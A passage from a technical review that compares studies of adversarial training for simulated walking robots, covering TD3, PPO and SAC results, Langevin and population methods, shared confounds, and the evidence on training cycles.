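Later results are weaker. Dong and colleagues also used TRPO and forces on the robot's body, but on undisturbed robots, controllers trained with one adversary scored about the same as those trained with none: 0.79 versus 0.78 on Hopper, 0.72 versus 0.77 on Half-Cheetah, and 0.84 versus 0.85 on Walker2d. Against new adversaries, training with one adversary clearly helped only on Hopper. Vinitsky and colleagues used PPO and found a slight loss on one set of Hopper tests and a gain on another.

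Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), who have no stake in populations or Langevin methods, report the least favourable comparison in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They tested the blended and probabilistic games of Tessler and colleagues against plain TD3, and against TD3 trained with random noise added to the motor commands, using at least ten seeds per method. For the two adversarial games, they reported whichever scored higher in each test, which should favour the games.

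| Robot | Test | No adversary | Random noise | One adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Undisturbed | 5548 | 5330 | 705 |
| Ant | Strongest attack | 719 | 2130 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah | Undisturbed | 9745 | 11167 | 1461 |
| HalfCheetah | Strongest attack | 2941 | 2902 | 676 |
| Walker2d | Undisturbed | 3953 | 3830 | 2616 |
| Walker2d | Strongest attack | 740 | 1064 | 1070 |
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 3155 | 2887 | 2865 |
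| Hopper | Strongest attack | 621 | 778 | 806 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the controllers trained with an adversary never learned to run well. On the other two robots, they resisted the strongest attack better than plain TD3, but controllers trained with random noise did almost as well. Training with a learned adversary had a large advantage only on the Hopper under a milder attack, where the controller scored 2381, compared with 1149 when trained with random noise and 1110 when trained with neither.

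### Why the results differ

The results may differ because the adversaries act on the robots in different ways. Pinto and colleagues aimed theirs at each robot's weak points. The adversaries of Tessler and colleagues and of Vinitsky and colleagues act through the motor commands and may not reach those points. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues followed Pinto and colleagues' setup and still found no gain on undisturbed robots.

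The learning algorithm may also matter. TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) both learn from the lower of two critics' predictions. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the two critics disagree more, so the lower prediction becomes a systematic underestimate. If the critics predict 100 and 60, the program learns from 60, which is 20 below their average. Such errors build up because each prediction feeds into the prediction for the step before. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant shortfall of 1 at every update grows to about 99. This explanation fits the poor results with TD3, but it doesn't account for Vinitsky and colleagues' finding of little benefit with PPO, which doesn't use two critics in this way.

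A third possibility is that the adversary helped mostly by making unreliable learning more reliable. Pinto and colleagues remark that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2D normally produced a stable walk. If the baseline already learns reliably, the adversary has less to improve. I expect this explains a good part of the disagreement over undisturbed robots, but no study has tested it by varying the algorithm and the adversary's powers separately.

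### An outside test of Langevin training

Reddi and colleagues compared MixedNE-LD with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, using SAC and ten seeds for each method. Their own method, QARL, gradually makes a single adversary less random. The table gives the average change relative to SAC with no adversary. "Robustness" is the return with no adversary present, but with conditions such as mass and friction changed.

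| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary, alternating training | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| One adversary, strength raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| One adversary, strength raised as the controller improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

MixedNE-LD gained twice as much robustness as alternating training and lost about three times as much performance. The larger robustness gain is some independent support for the claim that MixedNE-LD copes better with changed masses and frictions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Langevin noise, because the adversary also differed, pushing on the robot's body in alternating training but supplying a tenth of each motor command in MixedNE-LD.

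The noise may also have affected only the early part of training. Each player trained for 200 rounds of five 500-step episodes, or 500,000 steps in total. The noise level shrank by a factor of 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵ per update, so with one update per step it would have fallen to 1% of its initial value after about 92,000 steps, less than a fifth of the way through training.

QARL's lead suggests that making the adversary learnable can matter more than mixing over adversaries. However, QARL draws several levels of randomness for the adversary in each round, so the controller faces several versions of the same opponent, and the method isn't purely single-adversary.

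None of these outside comparisons includes a population of learned adversaries. The comparison by Dong and colleagues comes closest to an outside test of one, because they were promoting their herd method but had no obvious interest in whether a uniform population beats a single adversary. Against new adversaries, training with the uniform population was clearly better than training with a single adversary only on the Hopper. Under random noise in the motor commands, training with a single adversary did better than the uniform population on Half-Cheetah (0.76 against 0.67) and Walker2d (0.80 against 0.36), and roughly matched the herd on both.

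### Confounds that the studies share

Researchers who propose a new method have little reason to tune its rivals, whether or not their method uses a population of adversaries, so the direction of the bias can change from paper to paper. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried four times as many settings for MixedNE-LD as for its baselines, whereas Reddi and colleagues used one noise schedule for MixedNE-LD on all 15 tasks.

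The adversary's strength can also determine the outcome of a comparison. Reddi and colleagues deliberately used strong disturbances, which suit a method that introduces the adversary gradually. *UACER* (2025) reuses their environments, but tunes the adversary's force separately for each task and caps it to keep the controller from collapsing. A comparison at only one strength can't show whether a single adversary that looks harmful would be useful at half that strength.

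Training budgets are just as uneven. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries shared a fixed number of simulator steps, while GRAD trained for up to five times as many steps as its alternating baselines on some robots.

Differences between methods can also arise by chance. If two methods have the same standard deviation s across training runs, their means must differ by about 1.3s to be two standard errors apart with five seeds per method, 0.9s with ten and 0.4s with 50. Kamalaruban and colleagues used five seeds, most of the population studies used ten, and Andam and colleagues used three. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) trains 17 controllers per method and reports the median because results vary so much between runs. Many of the reported leads on single robots are too small to trust at five or ten seeds, although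 a lead that recurs across several robots is more convincing.

### Evidence on cycling

The tests above don't detect cycling because they are run only on finished controllers. Detecting it requires saving both players at intervals during training and playing each saved controller against each saved adversary. In the wind game, successive controllers in alternating training score 0, 0, −4, −4 and 0 against the first wind. The recovery at the end distinguishes a cycle from ordinary forgetting, where the score falls and stays low. An experimenter who saved the players only at every fourth move would miss the cycle, because the pair would be the same each time and training would appear to have settled.

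This test takes little computation by the standards of the field. With 20 saved policies per player, 20 episodes per pairing and 1,000 steps per episode, it takes 8 million simulator steps, compared with the 70 million that Vinitsky and colleagues used to train one controller. The robot studies discussed here, from Pinto and colleagues to GRAD, don't include it in their main results. The nearest evidence from robotics comes from the drone experiments, in which pursuers trained against the latest opponent got worse at following an earlier one. This shows forgetting, but not a return to earlier behaviour.

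Almost all the direct evidence on cycling comes from simpler games. Mathematicians have proved that it occurs in matrix games and small continuous games, and Lanier and colleagues observed it on a five-by-five grid. In card games such as Leduc poker, researchers can measure exploitability exactly, which shows whether a population method approaches equilibrium but not whether competing methods cycle. For walking robots, cycling is a plausible explanation of unstable training, but nobody in these studies has checked it directly.
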